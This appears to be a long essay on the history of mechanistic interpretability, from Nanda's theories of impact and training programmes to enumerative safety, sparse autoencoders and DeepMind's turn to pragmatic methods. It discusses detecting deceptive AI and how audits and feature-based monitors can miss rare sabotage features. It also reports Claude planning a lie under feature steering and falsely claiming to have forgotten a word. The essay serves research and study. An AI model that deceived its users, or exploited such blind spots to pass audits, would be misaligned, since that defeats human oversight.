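### Funding the search for deception

Funders later became more specific. Open Philanthropy's 2021 request had listed four research directions, and in 2025 it issued another call for technical safety research, with about $40 million for work in 21 areas. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* announced a pilot programme offering between $300,000 and $1 million a project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Applicants could also propose ways to steer models towards truthfulness or apply their methods to real-world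 cases. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded the organisation, had also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

Deception had been on Olah's list as well. He suggested asking whether a model represents a statement as false and produces it anyway, or whether it is trying to make someone believe the falsehood. But this was one question among several, and he was happy to fund work that simply improved understanding of networks. A programme aimed at deception is easier to judge, because researchers can build models that lie and count how many a tool detects. It is also narrower. A good lie detector doesn't have to explain the rest of the model, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to test for, and finding those was Olah's main reason for wanting the research.

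## 2022: how interpretability became the usual first project for newcomers

In March 2022 Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, posted *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of 19 arguments he had heard for why mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk. He later added a note saying that the list took him one to three hours and that he was very satisfied with what he got for the time. He warned that many of the arguments overlapped and that he could have cut the list substantially.

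Eight of the 19 are about checking or training particular models. People could audit a finished or half-trained model, look only for deception, or give interpretability tools to trustworthy AI systems that would use them on more powerful ones. Four are about understanding AI in general, such as finding out whether the failures theorists worry about occur. Five are about changing what people do. For example, companies that can inspect one another's models might trust one another more, and regulators could demand an inspection before release.

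That leaves microscope AI and an entry that reads "do we even need a theory of impact?", meaning an account of how a piece of work leads to a good result. The entry continues with a rhetorical question: in what world wouldn't it help to understand how black-box systems work? The question implies that interpretability is robustly beneficial. One counterexample is a world where developers learn from an interpretability paper how to fix a flaw that was holding them back. Nanda himself gave a similar answer on the podcast AXRP in 2023, when he said that faster capabilities were by far his strongest guess for how his work might do net harm.

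A small discussion group rated each argument out of ten. Grouped by subject, the arguments came out in these places:

| Kind of argument | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Checking or training particular models | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13 |
| Understanding AI in general | 1, 4, 7, 11 |
| Changing what people do | 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 |
| No theory of impact needed | 15 |
| Microscope AI | 17 |

The highest-rated argument was that researchers could look inside a model to find out why it gives misaligned answers, which would speed up other alignment work. Auditing for deception came second and auditing in general third. Nanda called the ratings "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and asked readers not to take them seriously.

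Supporters of interpretability disagreed about when to use its tools. Nanda favoured auditing finished models. He reasoned that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so deception that never shows in its outputs might still be easy to detect in its internals. Similarly, he wouldn't know how to hide a deceptive thought from aliens reading his mind. Others thought a model might evade an audit by forming habits that lead to bad actions without any deceptive thinking at the time. They preferred to use the tools during training, to steer the model away from deception before it became good at it. Nanda doubted that any tool would stay reliable if used this way.

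### Nineteen routes or one

Nanda later wrote that his main point was that interpretability could help in many ways. He thought it better to keep many of them in mind than to work backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change". A reader of the long list could easily conclude that something on it was bound to work.

Suppose each argument has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one of the 19 is right is about 86%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance is 10%. If 15 depend on the breakthrough and the other four are independent, the chance is 41%.

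Many of the arguments require an inspection method that works. Without one, a regulator can't usefully demand inspections, and companies won't trust each other because of them. *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise from a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, sorts such arguments by how much a person has to understand, how much of the model they have to explain, and whether they need the internals at all. Finding a dangerous ability is useful even if the method is crude, but people have to be extremely thorough to be sure that a model has none.

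Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If they can explain 30% of the model and find nothing, the chance only falls to about 7%. To get it down to 0.1%, they would have to explain about 99% of the model.

Supporters answered that partial success would still be worth something. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described a series of fallbacks. If nobody can understand a whole model, people might still understand the part that handles social reasoning and check whether the model is being manipulative. Failing that, tools might catch some problems some of the time, or at least show society how common problems are as models improve. Nanda described a similar scale on AXRP. He said that finding misalignment in one model would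 be reasonably useful, though not incredibly so, if it took a team two years of hard work, and more useful if it took them a day.

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood, thought that *mechanistic* interpretability would probably have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful, because simpler methods that don't build up from small parts could answer the same questions. He was commenting on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the best-known criticism of Nanda's list. To meet Greenblatt's standard, researchers would have to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and account for 90% of what training had put into it. He guessed that the work on curve detectors, which had recovered about half of the lost performance, accounted for well under 10% by this measure. A full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would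 take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

The fallback arguments for interpretability have held up better than the ambitious ones. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts that people can generally improve their safeguards, but argues that without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor testing from the outside will make those safeguards highly reliable against superintelligence. If that is right, the arguments that require near-complete understanding all fail, but interpretability can still be justified as a way to improve the odds.

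Nanda didn't weigh any harms in his list, and even 19 independent benefits wouldn't make a field robustly beneficial if the harms outweighed them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, made this objection in 2023, arguing that anyone who lists theories of impact should also explain why the benefits outweigh the possible harms.

### A field that beginners could enter

Newcomers may never have relied much on such arguments, because the work was appealing in itself. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah asked listeners to imagine an alien organism that could do what neural networks do, and said biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it. Many of those listeners were probably deciding what to work on, since 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. The host mentioned a survey that had found Olah was among the people the show's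 listeners followed most.

Interpretability was also unusually practical for a beginner. In October 2022 Redwood Research announced REMIX, a research programme in Berkeley for 30 to 50 people that winter. Redwood offered to pay participants and house them for at least a month. They needed to know some programming and linear algebra but needed no interpretability experience. Redwood was keen on people who had done empirical science in other fields, such as economics or biology. Participants would probably work on GPT-2-small, which has about 124 million parameters, roughly 1/1,400 as many as GPT-3.

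Experiments on such a model are easier than experiments on animals, because a researcher can rerun the model with one word changed and everything else the same, and can read almost any number inside it. REMIX participants were due to reproduce results about induction heads by the second day. By the fifth, they were due to reproduce some of Redwood's recent work on how GPT-2-small chooses between two names. For example, if a sentence says that Bob and Alice went shopping and stops just before naming the person Alice hands an apple to, the model predicts "Bob". Redwood's researchers had worked out which attention heads were involved and what each one did.

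Easy experiments can still mislead. When the researchers removed the influence of the circuit they thought was mainly responsible, the model still answered "Bob" almost as well as before because other heads compensated. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuit gives "Bob" 8 points of support and other heads give it 2. If the other heads rise to 7 when the circuit is removed, total support falls only from 10 to 7, and a careless experimenter would conclude that the circuit had contributed 3. Redwood therefore planned to require participants to use *causal scrubbing*, a method that derives many tests from a proposed explanation. These tests can disprove an explanation but can't confirm it.

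In the announcement, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris called this kind of research "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best rather than where he dropped them, because Redwood had chosen behaviours that it expected to be easy to explain. An early attempt to explain how the model chooses between "is" and "was" had found a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris suspected that this was more typical. He thought the research would probably be worth the effort, but he distrusted that judgement enough that the decision to go ahead rested partly on what he called more boring reasons, such as training people.

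In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, one researcher argued that interpretability gives quicker feedback, has more settled methods, and is much easier to enter with a machine learning background than conceptual work, which tries to clarify what alignment means and how it could fail. The researcher added that people rarely do good work if they never seem to make progress or aren't sure what problem they are solving. Neel Nanda helped with this by publishing a list of 200 open problems for others to try. For a later round of mentoring, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned, which in most sciences would be too little time for a newcomer to produce work worth judging.

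These are good reasons for a student to choose interpretability and for a teacher to recommend it. But a subject can be cheap, quick and absorbing without being important, so they are much weaker evidence that interpretability reduces the risk from AI.

### Fourteen projects out of sixteen

By 2023, some training programmes were producing a lot of interpretability research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning to people who want to work on AI safety. Its six-week course that summer covered reinforcement learning and training at scale as well as interpretability, but by Segerie's count, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Segerie also reported that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many people as its hackathons on other technical subjects. At three recent bootcamps he knew of, all the students had started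 out interested in interpretability.

He had picked examples that supported his case, and figures from MATS, a larger programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, are more mixed. In the summer of 2023, about a fifth of MATS final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluating models or demonstrating their dangers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that interpretability of some kind featured in 52% of presentations by the following winter's 63 participants. The 52% covers a wider range of work than the summer's fifth, so the two figures don't show a rise.

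The winter figure also reflects who was teaching, because MATS chooses its mentors first and then finds participants to suit them. Nanda took 30 people into a month of online training that winter and kept ten for the research phase, nearly a sixth of everyone in the programme. A field with energetic mentors attracts students, some of whom become mentors themselves, and this can continue whether or not the original case for the field was sound.

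Rocket and colleagues saw a danger that a programme of around 60 people could accidentally change the composition of technical AI safety, a field they put at about 500 researchers. If half of one such group went on to work on interpretability, that would be about 30 people, or 6% of the field. They planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in later rounds.

Another commenter on Segerie's post was worried because promising university students they knew had put a lot of effort into interpretability mainly out of deference to Redwood's programmes and to people like Nanda. The commenter thought the same deference could lead newcomers to drop the subject because they had heard that Redwood was moving away from it. If such deference was common, the number of newcomers in the field is weak evidence of how many people had examined the case for interpretability.

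### Segerie's objections

Segerie also blamed himself. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, had gone into interpretability "without asking too many questions", and had then sent too many other people there. He still considered it an excellent way to interest students in AI research, but thought most of them would be better off doing something else afterwards. Competition for places had also become a problem, because people who tried hard to get into the interpretability streams at MATS and failed often lost motivation.

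Segerie argued that there is a more direct way to get almost anything people want from interpretability. For example, he thought people who wanted companies to cooperate should work on governance, and that ordinary prompts could show the public that models can deceive. He wanted more people to work on technical problems in regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Nanda's discussion group had also ranked cooperation and regulation in the last two places, although its members supported interpretability research. Segerie called his own agenda of slowing AI down by spreading a culture of safety "robustly beneficial", a phrase people were by then using for rival plans.

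He also objected that interpretability implicitly reinforces the idea that people must build powerful and dangerous AI and then align it, whereas he wanted them not to build it yet. He thought this objection might be the most important.

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the way Segerie judged research. Ngo argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough to recommend it. But he agreed that, judging by Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

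Segerie replied that this argument would justify too much, since people could make it for any new science. Ngo then offered a test, which was to look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. Interpretability passes this test, as has much good science. But the test picks out research that will probably discover something. Unlike Galileo's work, AI safety research has a deadline, and the test doesn't show whether a discovery will come in time or be safe.

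Ngo answered the objection about building dangerous AI by arguing that people can only make AI safe by design if they understand what happens inside it. Ngo also distrusted any argument that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad, but admitted that such arguments can be correct. Segerie wanted to see the good weighed against the bad. Neither had evidence about how much interpretability encourages anyone to build more powerful models.

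Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability as a source of tools that could later improve other safety methods or make them possible. For example, if people could check what a model was thinking when it answered, they could hold a debate between two AI systems in which each criticises the other's private reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah didn't predict which tools would come out of current work. But Shah had become less excited about working out by hand how a model carries out one simple task, which is close to what the standard beginner's project involved, because such projects kept reusing familiar techniques.

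Shah also pointed out that Segerie's complaints applied to nearly all attempts to build aligned models, and suggested that the title should have criticised alignment research in general. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and had chosen interpretability partly because it was a narrower topic to practise writing about.

### Would they have done something else?

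A former organiser of ARENA objected to Segerie's use of the 14 projects. The organiser said the projects were mainly meant to give people practice in engineering and group work, and that ARENA hadn't pushed participants to choose a safety topic. Many had picked interpretability because they were spending their time around people who worked on it. The organiser doubted that interpretability was drawing researchers away from other safety work, and had personally chosen it "instead of a finance career", but conceded that the course had perhaps focused on it too much.

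This is the right question to ask about displacement, and a little algebra shows what depends on it. Let v be the value of a newcomer's work on interpretability, u the value of the other safety work that the same person might have done, and d the share of newcomers who would really have done that other work. On average, each newcomer who chooses interpretability then adds

v − d × u

If other work is worth twice as much as interpretability (u = 1, v = 0.5) and 40% of newcomers would have done it, the field gains 0.1 per person, even though Segerie is right about the value of the work. If 60% would have done it, the field loses 0.1 per person. If interpretability turns out to be useless, v is zero and any displacement does harm.

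Nobody seems to have measured d for interpretability. Rocket and colleagues asked MATS participants what they would have done that winter without the programme. About a quarter said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with one, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. The question was about the programme, not interpretability, but the answers suggest that some newcomers would have stayed in safety research anyway and others would have left, so the organiser's story is probably true of some people and Segerie's worry of others.

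Segerie reviewed his own arguments more than a year later. He thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability would speed up capabilities much, and he had been too pessimistic about how much progress was possible. He also regretted dismissing the value of simply understanding models better. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he still wanted newcomers to spread out over more kinds of work, so his remaining objection was mainly about opportunity cost. He was pleased that ARENA and MATS had broadened what they taught.

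Both programmes have since grown more competitive. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in the summer of 2026, compared with 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, which 26 people completed. The course spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations of language models, and included new material on *AI control*, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Participants rated themselves 3.7 out of 10 in both interpretability and evaluations when they arrived, and 6.4 in interpretability and 7.3 in evaluations by the end.

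## 2022 to 2026: the hope of checking every feature in a model

In 2022, some of the field's leading researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check that none was dangerous, a plan that became known as *enumerative safety*. This was far more ambitious than a typical beginner's project at the time, which explained one behaviour of one small model.

A complete list would let an auditor make a claim of the form

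for every feature f in the model, f is not dangerous.

Such a claim would hold even if the model had passed every test by pretending. No other use of interpretability could offer as much, and this one would matter most if pessimists are right that models will deceive their developers and ordinary tests will fail.

### An idea slightly older than its name

In June 2022 Evan Hubinger published an outline of the advances interpretability would need. He distinguished tools that sometimes find something important from tools that can support a claim about a whole model, an ability he called *worst-case transparency*.

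Three months later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) based a safety strategy on listing a model's features. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but nobody knew how to show this. They thought a list of all features would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. It might also reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, since it would in some sense cover everything the network does.

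The name "enumerative safety" seems to come from the same paper. According to its contributions statement, Nelson Elhage recognised the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei articulated it further. A year later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defined the term as explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model won't behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. The paper calls this an "ambitious dream".

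In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the same goal as a "north star" for his team. People want to know that a model will never lie, he wrote, but machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on familiar data, which is poor evidence about the worst case in an unfamiliar situation. A complete set of features might let researchers cover all of a model's behaviour. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it had a significant chance of failing. The people who proposed enumerative safety therefore didn't oversell it, though the prospect of one day guaranteeing a model's behaviour was an attractive one for a young field to offer.

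### Five features in two numbers

The main obstacle is superposition. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said the field's impact on safety seemed increasingly likely to "rise or fall" on it.

To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a tiny network for which they knew every feature, because they had made up the data. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A grid of weights W squeezes it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and the same weights, turned on their side (Wᵀ), try to recover the original:

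h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the rule that turns anything below zero into zero, and b is a list of adjustable numbers. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so mistakes about important features cost more.

In one experiment, a network had five features to store and only two numbers in its middle layer. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

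Five features can fit into the two middle numbers if they are arranged as a regular pentagon. In this invented example, each row gives the two middle numbers, rounded, when one feature has a value of 1 and the others are absent.

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| 3 | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.14 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the middle numbers by that feature's row, adds the results and then adds b, which is −0.45 here. If only feature 2 is present, its own row gives 0.37² + 1.14² = 1.44, and adding b leaves about 1, which is correct. The rows for features 1 and 3 each give about 0.44, which b cancels. The rows for features 4 and 5 give negative numbers, which ReLU turns into zero, so the four absent features all correctly come out as zero.

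Errors arise when features appear together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the middle numbers are 0.23 and 0.71, and the outputs for both features are zero. The output for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.44. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of this research, gives a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

Storing three extra features improves the network's overall performance because it causes mistakes mainly when features appear together, which is rare. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more appear together in only about 8% of inputs. The improvement also depends on the ReLU, which removes small amounts of interference. Without it, a network of this kind never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

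Neither middle number alone is enough to identify the active feature. The first number, for example, is 0.37 for feature 2, for feature 5, and for feature 1 at about a third of its full strength. Reading both numbers is usually enough, but features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same pair as feature 2 at 62% strength. No tool could tell these two cases apart from those two numbers alone, so an inspector could only guess that the more common one was true.

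These middle numbers aren't quite neurons, because they don't pass through an activation rule. When Elhage and colleagues added one, common features got their own neurons and rare features shared neurons. Language models seem to require a great many rare features. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that such models contained information about several members of their group, although those members' names presumably made up far less than one in a million tokens of the training text.

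Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so they are solid for toy networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the neat geometric shapes would. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with every feature equally important, and shows that the number of features the network represents depends on both its width and the data. The network can store more features than it has dimensions and still leave others out, so an auditor can't work out how many features to list just by counting neurons.

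### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the hidden features in an ordinary model after training, or make models whose features are easier to find.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that training models without superposition hadn't produced neurons with single meanings, even when they forced a network to use only one neuron at a time. They explained why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about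 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the neuron toward responding to two features.

They had more success with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations using a long list of directions, called a dictionary. If x is now the list of activations, the description is

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each f is how active that direction is. Training minimises

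(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The λ term penalises activity, so training pushes the autoencoder to explain each set of activations with as few entries as possible. In the pentagon, it could describe the pair 0.37 and 1.14 as feature 2 at strength 1, or as features 1 and 3 both at strength 1.62. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours feature 2, which is normally right. But the same preference gives the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 really are present together, so sparse autoencoders rely on the features being rare, much as the network does.

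Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful one might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot use.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To separate such mixtures into features, the researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that together the features explained a "non-trivial portion" of what the layer did.

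This was an advance, since ordinary neuron layers had been hard to interpret in earlier work on language models. But Bricken and colleagues had looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and hadn't found a satisfactory one. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to list every feature, because they wouldn't know when the list was complete.

### Sixty percent of London

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. It applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries.

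The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in computer code and for functions that add numbers. Many responded to text in several languages, and some responded to images even though the autoencoders had trained only on text. Changing a feature's strength also changed what the model did. When the researchers turned up the code-error feature on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they turned it down on a program with a typo, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the typo.

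Some features were directly relevant to safety, including ones for flattery, secrecy, biological weapons and treacherous turns. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

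That case is some of the best evidence for the approach, because the researchers hadn't predicted that a feature for internal conflict would be involved. A probe looks for one known concept, so somebody would have had to think of internal conflict first. Still, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

They also reported what was missing. The model could name every London borough when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working entries, though a few of the dead ones may have been active only very rarely.

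They also found that a concept usually got its own dictionary entry if it was common enough in the training text, and that larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. They expected to need roughly a billion working entries to cover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows in proportion to both the number of entries and the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues thought the data might have to grow in step with the entries. If so, the computing power needed grows with the square of the number of entries. Going from 12 million entries to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would take about 7,000 times as much computing power, for one layer of one model. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding the rest with their methods would take much more computing power than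 training the model had.

At one minute per feature, reading a list of a billion features would also take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Templeton and colleagues used AI models to describe and score features, which makes the work feasible. But Olah had worried in 2023 that an AI used to audit another AI might be untrustworthy too, and might fail in the same cases as other safeguards.

### Knowing about lies

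Finding a feature for deception in a model gives researchers little evidence about whether the model is dangerous. In his 2023 critique, Segerie objected that no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model with the goal of hurting people or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. He compared features to atoms, because people can learn little about whether a substance is dangerous from the properties of its individual atoms.

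Elhage and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They hoped to show that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. In a footnote to their strategic section, they wrote that a model without any feature for deceptive behaviour wasn't quite what they wanted, since any model that represents the world has to represent unpleasant behaviour too. A model with no concept of lying couldn't follow *Othello* or help to detect fraud.

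Understanding circuits is a better goal than checking a list of features, but a much harder one. An auditor can check a list one feature at a time, but a claim about circuits requires knowing how every relevant feature affects every other. Templeton and colleagues also noted that a model can refer to something by combining features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, a plan to mislead someone might consist of features that each look innocent. With 12 million features, there are about 72 trillion pairs to consider, and far more groups of three.

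### Whether there is a list to complete

The hope of checking every feature assumes that a model consists of a definite set of features, which researchers only have to find. In 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in a personal essay that this assumption might be false.

Smith thought there was good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions, but he doubted that everything a network does comes down to such directions, each with a simple meaning. For example, he thought a network might keep track of how many times it had repeated a step. The count would matter to the computation but wouldn't correspond to anything in the text, so a researcher who looked only at which texts activated it might never work out what it was.

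A network may also encode knowledge without having a feature for it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith pointed out that a chess player can move a knight correctly without looking up a rule about knights. The knowledge may lie in the way many small habits work together. If so, the London boroughs may be missing because the dictionary was too small or because some of them had no feature to find.

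Making the dictionary bigger wouldn't necessarily help. Smith imagined a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, which wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately. Sharkey and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every piece of data, which would reconstruct the activations very well without explaining anything.

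Real dictionaries show signs of this. San Francisco had one feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Leask, Nanda and others state the problem in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites. If the length and contents of the list depend on settings the researcher picks, it's hard to say what a complete list would be.

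Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have disproved, for some models, the claim that every concept is a direction. Smith didn't conclude that sparse autoencoders were useless, and he continued to work on them. Sparse autoencoders can be helpful even if only some concepts are directions, but enumerative safety requires that all of them are.

Olah suggested a possible reply in his 2023 essay. He had noticed that features in image models often come in families, like the curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and hoped that larger structures of this kind would make huge numbers of features manageable. He compared this to a database, which people can understand without reading every entry. One of Smith's readers similarly thought that there were better safety arguments for interpretability than listing features, such as finding a model's general ways of approaching problems.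 Both ideas are plausible, but auditors who check patterns instead of every feature have to show that no familiar pattern contains a dangerous exception, which is the kind of guarantee that the list was supposed to provide.

### The danger of a clean result

An incomplete list of a model's features can do harm if people trust it too much. This is the most direct way sparse autoencoders could undermine the claim that interpretability is robustly beneficial. The danger is greater because the dictionaries they learn are more likely to miss rare concepts than common ones, and a very rare concept may be the reason a model misbehaves only in special circumstances.

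Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a feature that leads to sabotage in some unusual situation. An auditor's dictionary covers 95% of what the model does day to day, but has only a 10% chance of including a feature this rare. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the model contains the feature falls from 10% to about 9.1%. An auditor who mistook the 95% for the chance of catching the problem would put it at about 0.6%. A company willing to accept a 1% risk would then release the model, whereas without the audit it might have kept looking or added other safeguards.

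Even features that do appear on the list may stay off in some cases that their labels cover. Sharkey and colleagues describe this problem, called *feature absorption*, using the example of a feature for words that begin with "e". If the dictionary also has an entry for "elephant", the autoencoder can keep fewer features active by leaving the first one off whenever that word appears. The feature then means "begins with e, except elephant", though its label probably won't include the exception. A feature labelled "deception" could have exceptions too, and a monitor based on it would miss them.

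The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them. An auditor who used the wrong data could miss one of a chatbot's most important behaviors.

Sharkey and colleagues also note that even a large dictionary can leave out information that matters to the model. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. The missing part wasn't just noise, since other researchers could predict much of it from the original activations.

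An autoencoder can score well on the usual summary measures and still have these problems. In tests that included networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, those measures often couldn't show whether an autoencoder's features came from learned computation. The tests also confirmed that some features clearly did come from it.

Auditors can avoid giving false assurance by stating the limits of their tools, for example by reporting that they found nothing but would probably have missed a rare feature. Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warned readers not to infer too much. The harm depends on how people use the result, and a company with a product to release has a reason to prefer the optimistic reading.

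### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that DeepMind then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A 2025 conference paper, cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), also reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

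These comparisons didn't quite test enumerative safety, because a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues had also compared the two methods, using only a handful of examples for each concept, and the autoencoder did better. They couldn't interpret the probes' directions, and mostly couldn't use them to steer the model as intended. Autoencoders may therefore still be better for exploring an unfamiliar model. But any auditor would want to check for harmful intent, and if a dictionary represents that concept poorly, there is little reason to expect it to do better on dangers that people can't name.

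In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, gave up on highly reliable guarantees. By December 2025 his team had replaced the goal of complete reverse engineering with what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would start from a problem that mattered for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks where they could check the answer.

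The pragmatic programme is probably a healthier way to do research, because researchers drop methods that don't beat a simple alternative. It suits the modest arguments on Nanda's 2022 list, but the field no longer promises to protect people against a deceptive model that passes every other test.

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided and said that years of work had produced little of practical value. They argued that the behaviour of a very large model may not compress into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They thought researchers should study a model's high-level representations, just as people study the weather through fronts and pressure systems rather than by following molecules.

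Their argument is strong against the hope of personally understanding a whole model. It is weaker against enumerative safety, because a computer could check an enormous list of features, although that brings back the problem of trusting the computer. The argument also doesn't apply to narrow questions, such as why a model gave one particular answer, because these may have short answers even if the whole model has no short explanation.

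Some researchers thought the problem was studying activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that splits up a network's weights instead, on the reasoning that the weights carry out the computation. One of its tests used the toy model from 2022, where the right answer is known. Each feature has its own column of W, so a successful method should find one part for each column. The toy model is a fair first test, but it is far simpler than a commercial language model.

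### Amodei's bet

Amodei, who had helped to develop the idea of enumerative safety, was the most prominent optimist. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and that Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the total were a billion, that would be 3%, or little more than 1% without the dead entries.

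By then Amodei was aiming for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Like Nanda, he no longer described a guarantee. A medical scan can find most tumours without listing every cell, but a clear scan doesn't rule out illness.

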